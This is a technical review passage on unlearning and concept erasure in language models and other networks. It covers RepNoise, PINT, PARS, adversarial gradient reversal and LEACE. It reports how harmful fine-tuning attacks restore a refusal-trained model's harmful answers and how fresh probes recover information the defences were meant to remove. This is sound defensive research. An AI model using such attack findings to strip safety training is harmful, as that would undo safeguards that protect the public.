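RepNoise could still work as a practical defence. Rosati and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. They attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 10,000 harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset, which covers subjects such as violent crime and animal abuse. A classifier then rated the model's answers to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before the attack, the model scored 0.05 with or without the defence. After attacks at three learning rates, the defended model scored 0.12 to 0.13 and the undefended one 0.72 to 0.74. The defence lowered accuracy on MMLU by only one percentage point.

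The attack used the same examples as the defence, which favours the defender. The defence still held when the researchers used separate halves of the data for attack and defence, with scores of 0.08 to 0.12. But training on 100 examples from another set of harmful questions, HEx-PHI, raised the score to 0.74, and so did a higher learning rate on the original data. Later researchers broke RepNoise with other attacks. The scores measure only whether a model gives harmful answers, so a low score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model's refusal has become harder to train away.

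Other tests in the paper cast doubt on information removal as the explanation for the resistance. Rosati and colleagues used a linear probe to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones based on the model's activations. With the settings behind the headline results, RepNoise lowered the probe's average accuracy by only 0.003. Putting much more weight on the ascent term lowered the accuracy significantly, but they chose the other settings because those resisted attacks better. The probe only classified answers as harmful or harmless, so its accuracy doesn't measure how much of an answer's content remained.

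With the noise term in the loss but no ascent term, the model's score after an attack was 0.74 to 0.77, no better than with no defence. With the ascent term but no noise term, the model resisted the weakest attack, but its score reached 0.71 under the strongest. The noise term clearly contributes something, but the experiments do not show that it does so by reducing I(X;Z).

### What later methods minimise

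Later bottleneck methods target the information in different places. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) penalises what a released output reveals about a labelled variable. Han and colleagues penalise information in the weights. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) works on a language model's next-token predictions. Almudévar and Ortega add a small layer to an image classifier and penalise information in its output. PINT, from *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026), targets a language model's last-layer activations.

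| Method | What it minimises | What the proof covers | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Strohmer | Information about S in the released output, plus a loss for Y | What the released output reveals about S | Tables, handwritten digits, photos of faces |
| Unlearning Information Bottleneck (Han and colleagues) | Information in the weights about the retained inputs, minus information about their labels | An upper bound on the first of these | Small image datasets |
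| Forgetting-MarI (Xu and colleagues) | The difference that forget text makes to average predictions | How well someone can detect that difference | GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B, on books |
| Representation Unlearning (Almudévar and Ortega) | A bound on information about forget inputs in the added layer's output | A noisy version of that layer | Image classifiers |
| PINT (Shkabrii and colleagues) | Statistical dependence between activations and next tokens | How often the model predicts forgotten tokens | Language models with up to 70 billion weights, including on WMDP |

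Xu and Strohmer's objective is the closest to fair representation learning. For the case where the output must reveal nothing about S, they derive an exact solution for certain measures of usefulness. It moves the data for each value of S to one common distribution, so that a record no longer reveals its group, and chooses that distribution to minimize the average squared movement. The method needs the value of S for every record. This is reasonable when S is a column in a table, such as sex, but a language model's training text isn't labeled this way when S is the answer to a hazardous question.

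Han and colleagues' objective penalises information about the retained inputs to prevent overfitting, and does not include S. The forgetting comes from a separate step that estimates how the weights would have changed without the unwanted data. A low penalty therefore does not limit how much information about that data remains in the weights.

#### A bound on average predictions

Forgetting-MarI is designed to remove only what the forget set adds to the retain set, so by design it keeps any hazardous fact that the retain set also supports. Its penalty is the information that a token gives about its source when the token is drawn either from the model's average predictions on retain text or from its average predictions on retain and forget text together. If the penalty is 0.01 bit and the two sources are equally likely, the best detector identifies the source correctly at most 56% of the time.

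However, a model's average predictions on the two sets can match even when its individual answers remain correct. Suppose it correctly answers every four-option multiple-choice question in both sets, and each letter is the right answer equally often. Its average prediction is then 25% for each letter in both sets, so the answers add nothing to the penalty. For large, varied collections of text, Xu and colleagues recommend also averaging over all positions. This version is only a lower bound on the original penalty, so reducing it to zero does not guarantee that the original is small.

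They also prove a bound for individual texts, on the gap between two scores for a forget text. One score uses the model's predictions after reading the text itself, and the other uses its predictions after reading a retain text. The gap is at most

2√2 / (γ(1 − α)) × √I

where I is the penalty, α is the retain text's share of the two texts combined, and γ is the lowest probability that either set of predictions gives to a token that actually occurs. If γ is 0.01 and the texts are equally long, keeping the gap below 0.1 nats per token requires a penalty below about 0.00000003 nats. Many words in ordinary text have a probability well below 0.01, which makes the requirement stricter still.

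#### An upper bound for a model that nobody runs

Representation Unlearning starts from an upper bound, as a guarantee requires. Almudévar and Ortega assume that the added layer's output has Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The divergence then becomes half the squared distance between two points, which is easy to minimise. Training moves the representation of each forget image towards those of images drawn from the whole dataset. But the published algorithm never adds the noise, so the bound applies to a different model from the one that makes the predictions.

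The bound is also too loose to serve as a certificate. It is lowest when every forget image moves to the average of all representations. The output then contains no information about which forget image went in, but the bound still equals half the total variance of the representations. With 512 coordinates of variance 1, that is 256 nats, or about 369 bits, while naming one of ten image classes takes only 3.3 bits.

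The bound works well as a training target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on the removed class fell from 94.4% to 1.9%, while accuracy on the others stayed at about 93%. Almudévar and Ortega limit their claim to attackers who use the model through an interface and cannot see its weights. The original encoder is unchanged, so anyone with the weights can remove the added layer.

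#### Making activations independent of the next token

PINT is the only one of these five methods with reported results on hazardous knowledge in language models. It replaces mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which a developer can compute directly from samples. Let p_v be the share of positions in the forget set where the next token is v. A function called a kernel maps each representation to a feature vector. Let μ_v be the average feature vector at the positions before v, and μ the average over all positions. PINT's version of HSIC is then

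HSIC = Σ p_v² ‖μ_v − μ‖²

with the sum running over all tokens. It is small when the representations before one token look, on average, like those before any other. A second term in the loss keeps representations of retain text close to their original values.

Shkabrii and colleagues prove that

accuracy − baseline ≤ C √HSIC

Accuracy is how often the model predicts the correct next token in the forget set. The baseline is how often it would be right if the correct tokens were shuffled, which accounts for lucky guesses of common words. C measures how sharply the model's prediction changes between similar representations. It can grow while HSIC shrinks, so a low HSIC alone does not guarantee a low bound. In the experiments, C never grew enough to cancel the benefit of a lower HSIC, and the bound fell along with the accuracy.

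A developer can measure the model's own accuracy on the forget set without any theorem. The proof also applies to other readers of the same representation, but C differs for each reader and has no upper bound. Since the network adds no noise, different passages usually produce different representations, so each representation in the forget set can still determine its next token, however small HSIC becomes. Rare tokens also add very little to HSIC because it squares their frequency. With the Gaussian kernel that PINT uses, a token that comes next at one position in a thousand can add at most two millionths. The name of a particular reagent or software command might well be that rare.

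PINT lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to chance, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. PINT also separated closely related facts better than RMU, which pushes all forget-set representations towards a single point. In a test with 1,024 invented people, the goal was to remove the occupations of 256 of them and keep their university subjects. Both methods reduced accuracy on occupations to near chance, but accuracy on subjects fell from 99% to 19% with RMU and only to 97% with PINT.

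Shkabrii and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the next token from each layer's activations. On a dataset about fictional authors, the best probe recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any of the six other methods they tried. But they trained the probes only on retain text, and an attacker who already has some of the removed facts could train a probe on those. In the main experiments, they did not test the effect of an attacker training the model further.

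## Adversarial training against a reader of the representation

Bottleneck methods replace mutual information with a formula that a developer can compute from samples. Adversarial training instead replaces it with a second network, the adversary, which is trained alongside the model to predict the harmful variable S from the representation Z. The model learns to make the adversary's predictions fail.

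### The game

The basic version has three networks. An encoder h turns an input into a representation Z. A classifier c predicts the useful variable Y from Z, and the adversary a predicts S from Z. Let L_Y and L_S be the cross-entropies of the two predictions. Training then looks for

min over h and c, max over a, of L_Y(h,c) − λ L_S(h,a)

The constant λ sets how much the encoder gains from the adversary's errors. Each training step goes as follows:

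1. The encoder turns a batch of inputs into representations.
2. The classifier and the adversary make their predictions, and each adjusts its own weights to make smaller errors.
3. The encoder adjusts its weights so that the classifier's errors shrink and the adversary's errors grow.

Gradient reversal does all of this in one pass. Training normally sends a gradient backwards from the loss, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. The developer inserts an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary that copies Z unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary sits above this layer, so it gets the ordinary gradient and improves, while the encoder below gets the reversed gradient and changes in ways that make the adversary worse.

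Ganin and Lempitsky introduced gradient reversal in 2015 for domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled data of one kind and has to work on data of another, such as scans from a different hospital. S is then the source of each example. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, set out the bound that motivates the method:

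error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + e

Here d measures how easily predictors of a given type can tell the two sources apart, and e is the lowest combined error that any single predictor of that type achieves on both. Hiding the source reduces d, and any reduction improves the bound, so hiding even half of the information is useful. Fairness researchers soon adopted the same adversarial training, with S as a person's sex or race. In fairness, as in removing hazardous knowledge, any remaining trace of S is a failure.

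### What a perfect adversary would prove

The lowest cross-entropy that any adversary can reach on Z is H(S|Z). If the adversary were always at this optimum, the encoder's reward would be

H(S|Z) = H(S) − I(S;Z)

H(S) is fixed, so the encoder could raise its reward only by lowering the mutual information I(S;Z). If even the optimal adversary could not get its loss below H(S), then I(S;Z) would be zero, and Z and S would be independent.

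"No better than chance" has to refer to cross-entropy here, because accuracy is enough only if all values of S are equally likely. Suppose 10% of texts are hazardous, and Z sorts the texts into two equal halves, one with no hazardous texts and one with 20%. The best guess is "harmless" in both halves, so the optimal adversary is right 90% of the time, the same as without Z. Yet Z provides 0.11 bits of information about S, whose entropy is 0.47 bits.

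A real adversary is rarely optimal, so its cross-entropy, like any other decoder's, gives only a lower bound on the information. To conclude that Z and S are independent, we must also assume that the adversary can represent the best predictor, has finished learning against the current encoder, has had enough data for its score to hold on new inputs, and has access to everything a later attacker will have.

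### A fresh attacker

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) checked how far to trust the adversary's score. They trained small recurrent networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the race, gender and age of each tweet's author. The race labels were a proxy that an earlier model had inferred from location and dialect. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing scored 50% and the attributes didn't help with the task.

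An encoder can learn S even when its training objective leaves S out. When the encoders were trained without an adversary, a new network that saw only their finished representations predicted the attributes with 59% to 72% accuracy. DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, revealed race with 84.7% accuracy, slightly more than a network trained directly to predict race. Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2020). In one of their experiments, a network trained to tell men from women in photographs also learned features that revealed race and identity, even for races absent from its training data.

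Elazar and Goldberg then added the adversary. In the sentiment experiment its accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, and after 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%. By the usual standard, race was gone. They froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a fresh network with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets, luck would rarely move a score by more than one percentage point. The other experiments had the same outcome:

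| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the sentiment task, the adversary cut the attacker's advantage over chance by more than half for race. For gender, it removed only 1.6 of 10.1 points, although the adversary's own accuracy was close to 50% in both cases.

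An accuracy of 56% implies an average leak of only about 0.01 bit per tweet, but some tweets evidently revealed much more about their authors than others. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and trained an attacker on each encoder. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 of the 10,000 tweets, and they were right about 776 of those. Ten independent guessers with 56% accuracy would agree that strongly on only about 300.

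### Does the result still hold?

Two studies from 2026 found the same kind of leak in quite different data. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained image models to detect fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and used gradient reversal to hide the patient's sex. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random man and a random woman in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Fresh probes scored about 0.95 after adversarial training and 0.96 to 0.98 on models trained without an adversary. Sex remained readable at all eight adversary strengths they tried.

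An output test could easily have missed this. For a third condition, a partly collapsed lung, some of the adversarially trained models gave only slightly different results for men and women, even though probes could still predict sex from the activations.

Paul and colleagues predicted the age of mice from gene activity while trying to hide sex, tissue, measuring equipment and the dataset each sample came from. The adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true attributes during training, as they should in a successful run. But a logistic regression, one of the simplest readers, still recovered a considerable amount of the hidden information afterwards. Its accuracy generally fell, though not steadily, as the adversary's weight in the objective grew, and it stayed above the level for shuffled labels.

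So the warning from 2018 still holds, although neither study repeats the original comparison between an adversary and a fresh copy of it. Adversarial training does not always fail this badly. In a smaller trial with a single random seed, Parikh and colleagues used several adversaries at once, and their strongest setting reduced the probes to 0.52 on the test images. The same setting missed their threshold on a second set of images. A developer would have needed a fresh attacker to distinguish this run from the ones that left sex almost fully readable.

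### Where the premises fail

#### Flexibility

A weak adversary cannot explain the gap between 49% and 56%, because the adversary and the attacker had the same architecture. Elazar and Goldberg also tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300. For gender, 8,000 units cut the attacker's lead over chance from 8.5 to 5.4 points. For age, 500 units cut it from 7.3 to 4.3 points, but 8,000 units raised it to 9.8, slightly more than with no adversary. For race in the sentiment task, none of the larger adversaries did better than the original.

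The adversary's flexibility still matters when the attacker uses a different type of reader. Parikh and colleagues also used the X-rays to test a method that removes linear traces of sex after a fixed transformation of the activations. Linear probes then performed close to chance, but nonlinear probes scored between 0.83 and 0.91. A method can therefore protect exactly against linear readers without protecting against nonlinear ones.

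#### Finishing the learning

The adversary chases a target that moves away from it. A game with two weights shows how it can sit at chance on average while Z gives S away completely. Let S be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the encoder produce Z = kS. The adversary predicts S from the sign of wZ, and its loss is

L_S = ln(1 + e^(−wk))

It is right about every input when w and k have the same sign, and wrong about every input when they have opposite signs. The adversary changes w to lower the loss, and the encoder changes k to raise it. If both learn at the same rate in very small steps, the changes are

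dw/dt = k/(1 + e^(wk))

dk/dt = −w/(1 + e^(wk))

Multiplying the first equation by w and the second by k and adding them gives zero, so w² + k² never changes and the two weights circle zero forever. The adversary's accuracy switches between 100% and 0%, and if the weights are small, it spends about half the time at each. Because k is zero only for an instant at a time, a newly trained reader could predict S perfectly at almost any moment.

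A full-sized network has many more ways to move information, and nobody has shown that this cycle caused the leaks in the experiments. The usual remedy is to give the adversary more training. Paul and colleagues updated it five times for every two encoder updates, and the attributes still leaked. Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting the adversary at intervals and starting its training early, but neither worked better than the simpler changes.

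Raising λ helped for gender and age but not for race, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%. Using five adversaries with different starting weights reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its task. A developer can therefore strengthen the adversarial training only up to a point before it fails, and none of these settings stopped the leak completely.

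#### Enough data

The attacker did better on new text, reaching 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The encoder therefore hid race somewhat less well outside its training tweets, but this was only part of the problem. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on nine tenths of the original training tweets and tested them on the rest, accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%.

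Rare words may also be part of the explanation. The tweets that the ten attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which they split evenly. The encoder has few chances to learn to hide what a rare word reveals. Hazardous text is full of rare technical terms, so this weakness would probably be worse there.

#### Seeing what the attacker sees

Results from an adversary that sees one noisy copy of a representation do not show what an attacker could learn from many copies. Parikh and colleagues tested three versions of a bottleneck that adds random noise to the activations. Probes given a single draw of the noise scored between 0.50 and 0.54, but all three versions failed when the probes used averages or repeated draws.

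### PARS: probes inside a language model

Reisizadeh and colleagues brought the game to unlearning in language models. Their method, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), uses probes at several layers as adversaries. Each probe is a replacement for the model's last layer. It takes the activations at layer ℓ and predicts the next token of the forget text, so it can write out whole answers instead of choosing among options. Here S is the forget text itself. The objective is

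min over θ of L_forget(θ) + α L_retain(θ) − (β/n) Σ L_ℓ(θ, φ*_ℓ)

The sum runs over n layers. L_ℓ is the cross-entropy of the probe at layer ℓ on the forget set, and φ*_ℓ denotes the probe weights that minimise it for the current model. The minus sign lowers the model's loss when even the best probe does badly. L_retain is the ordinary loss on text the model should keep. L_forget comes from an existing unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the model less likely to produce the forget-set answers. PARS without its probes is therefore roughly NPO, so NPO is the most informative comparison.

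They ran PARS on two benchmarks with four probed layers each. TOFU consists of questions about invented authors, and the model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to forget 20 of them. MUSE-News consists of BBC news articles, which Llama-2-7B had to forget. Lower scores in the table mean less leakage:

| Test | Before unlearning | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: correct answers | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
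| TOFU: correct at least once in 64 tries | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| TOFU: correct answers after relearning | – | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| MUSE-News: copying articles | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| MUSE-News: copying articles after relearning | – | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE-News: answering questions | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE-News: answering questions after relearning | – | 50.1 | 45.3 |

Relearning here means 75 steps of further training on part of the forget set. The probes clearly help on MUSE-News, where the model recovers much less of the articles' wording. On TOFU, they improve the first score but make no difference after relearning, and the model still answers nearly three quarters of the questions correctly at least once in 64 tries. The probes add about two hours to training runs of one to two hours and increase memory use by 15% to 50%.

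Reisizadeh and colleagues describe larger gains than their tables support. They report "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, although the score is 13.0. They also say that, after relearning, PARS reduces copying by 61% and question answering by 19% compared with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. The scores in their table give reductions of 35% for copying (26.8 against SAM's 41.3) and 10% for question answering (45.3 against 50.1).

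One of the TOFU results may be a warning sign. The paper reports a score that is lower when the model assigns the forget text a lower probability. The score was −1.8 before unlearning, between −3 and −7 after the other methods, and −104.6 after PARS. The paper counts the PARS score as the best result, because low scores usually mean that a model has not memorised a text. But a model that had never seen the text probably would not assign it such a low probability. If other unfamiliar text still gets normal scores, an attacker could use the extreme ones to identify what the developer removed. Any adversarial game that rewards a reader's errors without limit has the same problem, because a reader that is reliably wrong has found the information, and an attacker can recover it by reversing the reader's guesses.

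#### What beating the probes shows

Defeating the probes that a developer trained against shows only that particular readers, after a particular amount of training, extracted little from particular layers. This measurement does not certify an upper limit on what another reader could extract, just as an adversary at 49% put no limit on the fresh attacker.

The probe tests also favour PARS. In one example, the question is what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John. A probe at layer 28 recovered the right year, 2005, from models treated with three other methods, but produced a phrase about Silicon Valley from the PARS model. However, layer 28 is one of the four layers that PARS had trained against. A harder test would use nonlinear probes, or a probe that reads two layers together. Separate probes can each fail even when a combined probe succeeds, just as the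 key and ciphertext of a one-time pad reveal the message only when combined.

The probes are also an imperfect measure of what the model knows. For Llama-2-7B, one probe has about 131 million weights, and PARS trains it on the same forget text that it then has to predict. The probe can memorise some of that text and use the activations only to identify the question. A low probe loss then reflects what the probe has memorised as well as what the model has. To raise such a probe's loss, the model has to obscure the question in its activations as well as the answer, which may make it worse at harmless questions on the same subject.

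Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test PARS on hazardous knowledge. They used the WMDP biology questions only to probe models treated with other methods. TOFU's invented authors appear nowhere else in a model's training, so forgetting them disturbs little else, whereas virology overlaps with much of ordinary biology. It is unknown whether the probes would still help with virology, or whether their benefit would last beyond 75 steps of relearning.

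## Guarantees against a stated class of readers

Even if one adversary cannot predict the harmful variable S, another reader still might. A stronger guarantee is a proof that every reader in a class chosen in advance will fail. The class can be as small as the linear readers or as large as every possible function. Most methods with such guarantees come from fairness research, where S is typically a person's gender or race.

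### Guardedness and usable information

Let V be a class of readers that includes every constant reader, meaning one that ignores the representation Z and always gives the same probabilities. Z guards S against V if no reader in V predicts S from Z with lower expected loss than the best constant reader. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) uses essentially this definition. On a four-choice question where each letter is equally likely to be correct, the best constant reader gives each letter 25% and has a cross-entropy of 2 bits, so Z guards the answer against V if no reader in V gets below 2 bits.

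Guardedness is all or nothing. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues introduced a graded version:

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z)

H_V(S) is the lowest cross-entropy that a reader in V can reach without Z, and H_V(S|Z) is the lowest with Z. If the best linear reader reaches 2 bits without Z and 1.4 bits with it, Z gives linear readers 0.6 bits of usable information about S. When the loss is cross-entropy, guardedness means that Z gives readers in V zero usable information about S.

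Enlarging V never lowers the usable information, because the best reader with access to Z may improve while the best constant prediction stays the same. A guarantee against one class therefore covers every smaller class inside it, but not necessarily a larger class that contains it. When V contains every function, usable information equals the mutual information I(S;Z), and guardedness means that Z and S are independent. If they were dependent, a reader that outputs the true probabilities p(s|z) would beat the best constant prediction.

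A guarantee against readers with limited computing power, rather than all readers, can be worth having if that class includes every reader the attacker could build. With encryption, for example, an intercepted message may have high mutual information with an enemy's plans and still be useless to someone without the key.

Like mutual information, usable information is an average, so it can be low even when a few inputs leak completely. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a pointwise version that scores one input at a time, which a developer could use to find such leaks. The score is negative when the reader would have done better on that input by ignoring Z.

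Usable information, unlike mutual information, can increase as a network processes a representation. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing can make existing information about S easier to use without adding any. A guarantee against linear readers at one layer can therefore fail at the next.

### Linear readers

A linear reader computes its scores for the possible answers as b + Az, where b is a fixed vector and A a fixed matrix. Its loss must be convex in the scores, meaning the loss at an average of several score vectors is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy is convex.

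Write S as a vector with a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for every other answer. Belrose and colleagues prove that Z guards S against linear readers exactly when every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with every coordinate of S. The covariance of coordinate i of Z with answer j is

Cov(Z_i, S_j) = P(S=j) × (E[Z_i|S=j] − E[Z_i])

Every answer has a positive probability, so zero covariance means that the average representation is the same for every answer.

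Equal averages are enough to defeat linear readers. For inputs whose answer is s, convexity gives

E[L(b + AZ, s) | S=s] ≥ L(b + A·E[Z|S=s], s)

If the average representation is the same vector m for every answer, the right side is the loss of the constant prediction b + Am. Every linear reader therefore has at least as high a loss as some constant prediction.

Equal averages are also necessary. Suppose that no linear reader beats the best constant prediction under cross-entropy. That prediction gives each answer j its overall frequency p_j. At this point the slope of the loss with respect to row j of A is

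E[(p_j − S_j)Z] = p_j (E[Z] − E[Z|S=j])

The slope must be zero at a minimum, so the average for answer j equals the overall average.

#### The smallest edit

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a formula that brings the covariance to zero:

r(z) = z − M⁺PM(z − E[Z])

M is a whitening matrix, which rescales the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened representation covaries with S, and M⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from z. With four possible answers, it removes at most three directions from a representation that may have thousands.

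Among all affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that achieve zero covariance, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(Z) − Z‖². This holds for every measure of length that comes from an inner product, so a developer need not choose how to weight the directions.

A two-number example shows how LEACE keeps the change small. Let S be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let u be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Z = (S + u, u). Only the first number covaries with S. Setting it to zero would remove S, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first number with the second, which gives (u, u) and a mean squared change of 1.

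Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT. After LEACE was applied to remove gender information, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance, while its accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another test, they removed information about 18 part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while an older iterative method removed 360 and still left the labels partly readable.

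Developers often use a simpler edit that subtracts the part of an activation lying along the difference between two class averages. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this edit is a special case of LEACE when the activations have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. For other activations, the edit still achieves zero covariance but may change the activations more than necessary.

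### A product that linear readers miss

Let Z = (x₁, x₂), where each number is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let S be their product.

| x₁ | x₂ | S = x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

The average of Z is (0, 0) for both values of S, so the covariance between Z and S is already zero and LEACE changes nothing. The best linear reader gives each value of S a probability of 50% and has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so Z gives linear readers no usable information about S. But a reader that multiplies the two numbers in Z is always right, and the mutual information I(S;Z) is the full 1 bit.

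A neural network can do this multiplication with one layer of two standard units. S equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1 in all four rows, and the two units can compute the absolute value. A linear reader applied to that layer's output then predicts S perfectly.

Even a linear rule can beat chance here, since predicting +1 only when x₁ + x₂ is above 1 is correct in three of the four rows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A second reader that sees only which side of the threshold each input falls on gains 0.31 bits about S. Belrose and colleagues mention a similar leak, where a second classifier uses the first one's probabilities, and note that the combination is no longer linear. The common summary that LEACE stops every linear classifier is therefore too strong if "stops" means "limits accuracy to chance".

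For deep networks, Belrose and colleagues propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to every layer in order. They fit each edit after making the earlier ones, because an edit changes all later activations. Scrubbing part-of-speech labels from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The model evidently relied on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The effect of training a model under such a constraint is less clear, since training might move the information into a nonlinear form.

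They also conjecture that no practical edit can hide S from an unrestricted nonlinear reader without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data are generated. In the worst case, Z contains S in encrypted form, and they suspect that removing S is at least as hard as decrypting it.

### Nonlinear readers

One way to extend LEACE is to compute a fixed set of nonlinear features and apply linear erasure to them. Including x₁x₂ as a feature would handle the product example. But the guarantee then covers only readers that are linear in the chosen features. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that an attacker can still combine those features nonlinearly. Three recent methods aim for full independence instead.

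#### Density matching

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) project Z onto fewer dimensions. They look for dimensions in which the representations have the same distribution for every value of S. In the product example, this means keeping either x₁ or x₂, since each number alone is independent of S.

RepNoise and density matching both use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the difference between distributions. RepNoise compares harmful activations with random noise, whereas density matching compares the groups with each other. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so a true MMD of zero between the groups makes Z independent of S.

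No theorem shows that training brings the MMD to zero, and a sample gives only an estimate of the true MMD. The stronger version of the method applies LEACE first, which gives it a proven guarantee, but only against linear readers. In tests on BERT representations of biographies, keeping 50 of 768 dimensions reduced a neural-network probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 54.1%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Removal was less complete for race in tweets, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 57.2% and chance was 50%.

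#### Obliviator

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small networks to reduce the dependence between the representation and S, measured by HSIC as in PINT. Each round has two steps:

1. A network lowers the HSIC with S while keeping the HSIC with the original representation high, and also with the useful variable Y if labels for Y are available.
2. The method selects nonlinear features of the result that align with the useful content and have zero measured covariance with S. These features become the input to the next round.

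With suitable kernels, the true HSIC is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. As with density matching, this result describes the training target, and there is no proof that training reaches it. Akbari and colleagues estimate HSIC from samples, using an approximation of the kernel.

They ran ten probes on each representation and reported the most accurate. Obliviator reduced accuracy on S to about chance on all three datasets. With a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier methods left accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance.

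One of their side experiments shows that a probe can fail to learn information that is still present. After a deeper network performed the erasure in a single step, neural-network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine, another type of classifier, reached about 80% accuracy. When the researchers compressed the same representation to fewer dimensions, the neural-network probes did about as well as the support vector machine.

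#### The encoder–decoder method

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to map Z to a representation Z′, and a decoder to reconstruct Z from Z′ and S together. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between Z′ and S. Since the decoder receives S separately, Z′ only has to contain the rest of the information in Z. In the product example, the encoder could keep x₁, and the decoder would recover x₂ as S × x₁.

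Their main theorem assumes that the reconstruction is perfect and that Z′ is independent of S. Z′ is computed from Z alone, so

I(Z;Z′) = I(S;Z′) + H(Z|S) − H(Z|Z′,S)

Independence makes the first term on the right zero, and perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. Z′ therefore retains H(Z|S) bits about Z, the most that any representation computed from Z can retain while being independent of S.

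Simai and colleagues present this as a guarantee of "perfect nonlinear guardedness", but the theorem assumes the independence that a developer would want to prove. Given that independence, it guarantees that nothing else is lost. Their result for imperfect reconstruction also covers only what Z′ preserves and does not limit how much Z′ leaks about S.

In practice the method preserves far more useful content than the other two:

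| Method, on BERT biographies | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | about 80% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder–decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

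The density-matching results come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the Obliviator and encoder–decoder results come from Simai and colleagues. The two teams used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little.

Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly. They measured the HSIC between Z′ and S on new tweets and compared it with the values after shuffling the labels. If Z′ and S were independent, this test would report dependence in about one of 20 samples. It reported dependence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000 tweets on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. So Z′ was not independent of race, and the 1,000-tweet samples were too small to show it. Z′ probably still reveals only a little about race, since the most accurate of three additional probes reached 57.3% on the first dataset, where chance was about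 50%.

### Bounding every reader at once

Two methods from fairness research restrict the encoder so that they can calculate a limit that applies to all readers, including ones that nobody has built.

Suppose S has two equally common values, 0 and 1, and let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of Z for each. The best possible reader always picks the value that makes the observed Z more likely. Its accuracy is

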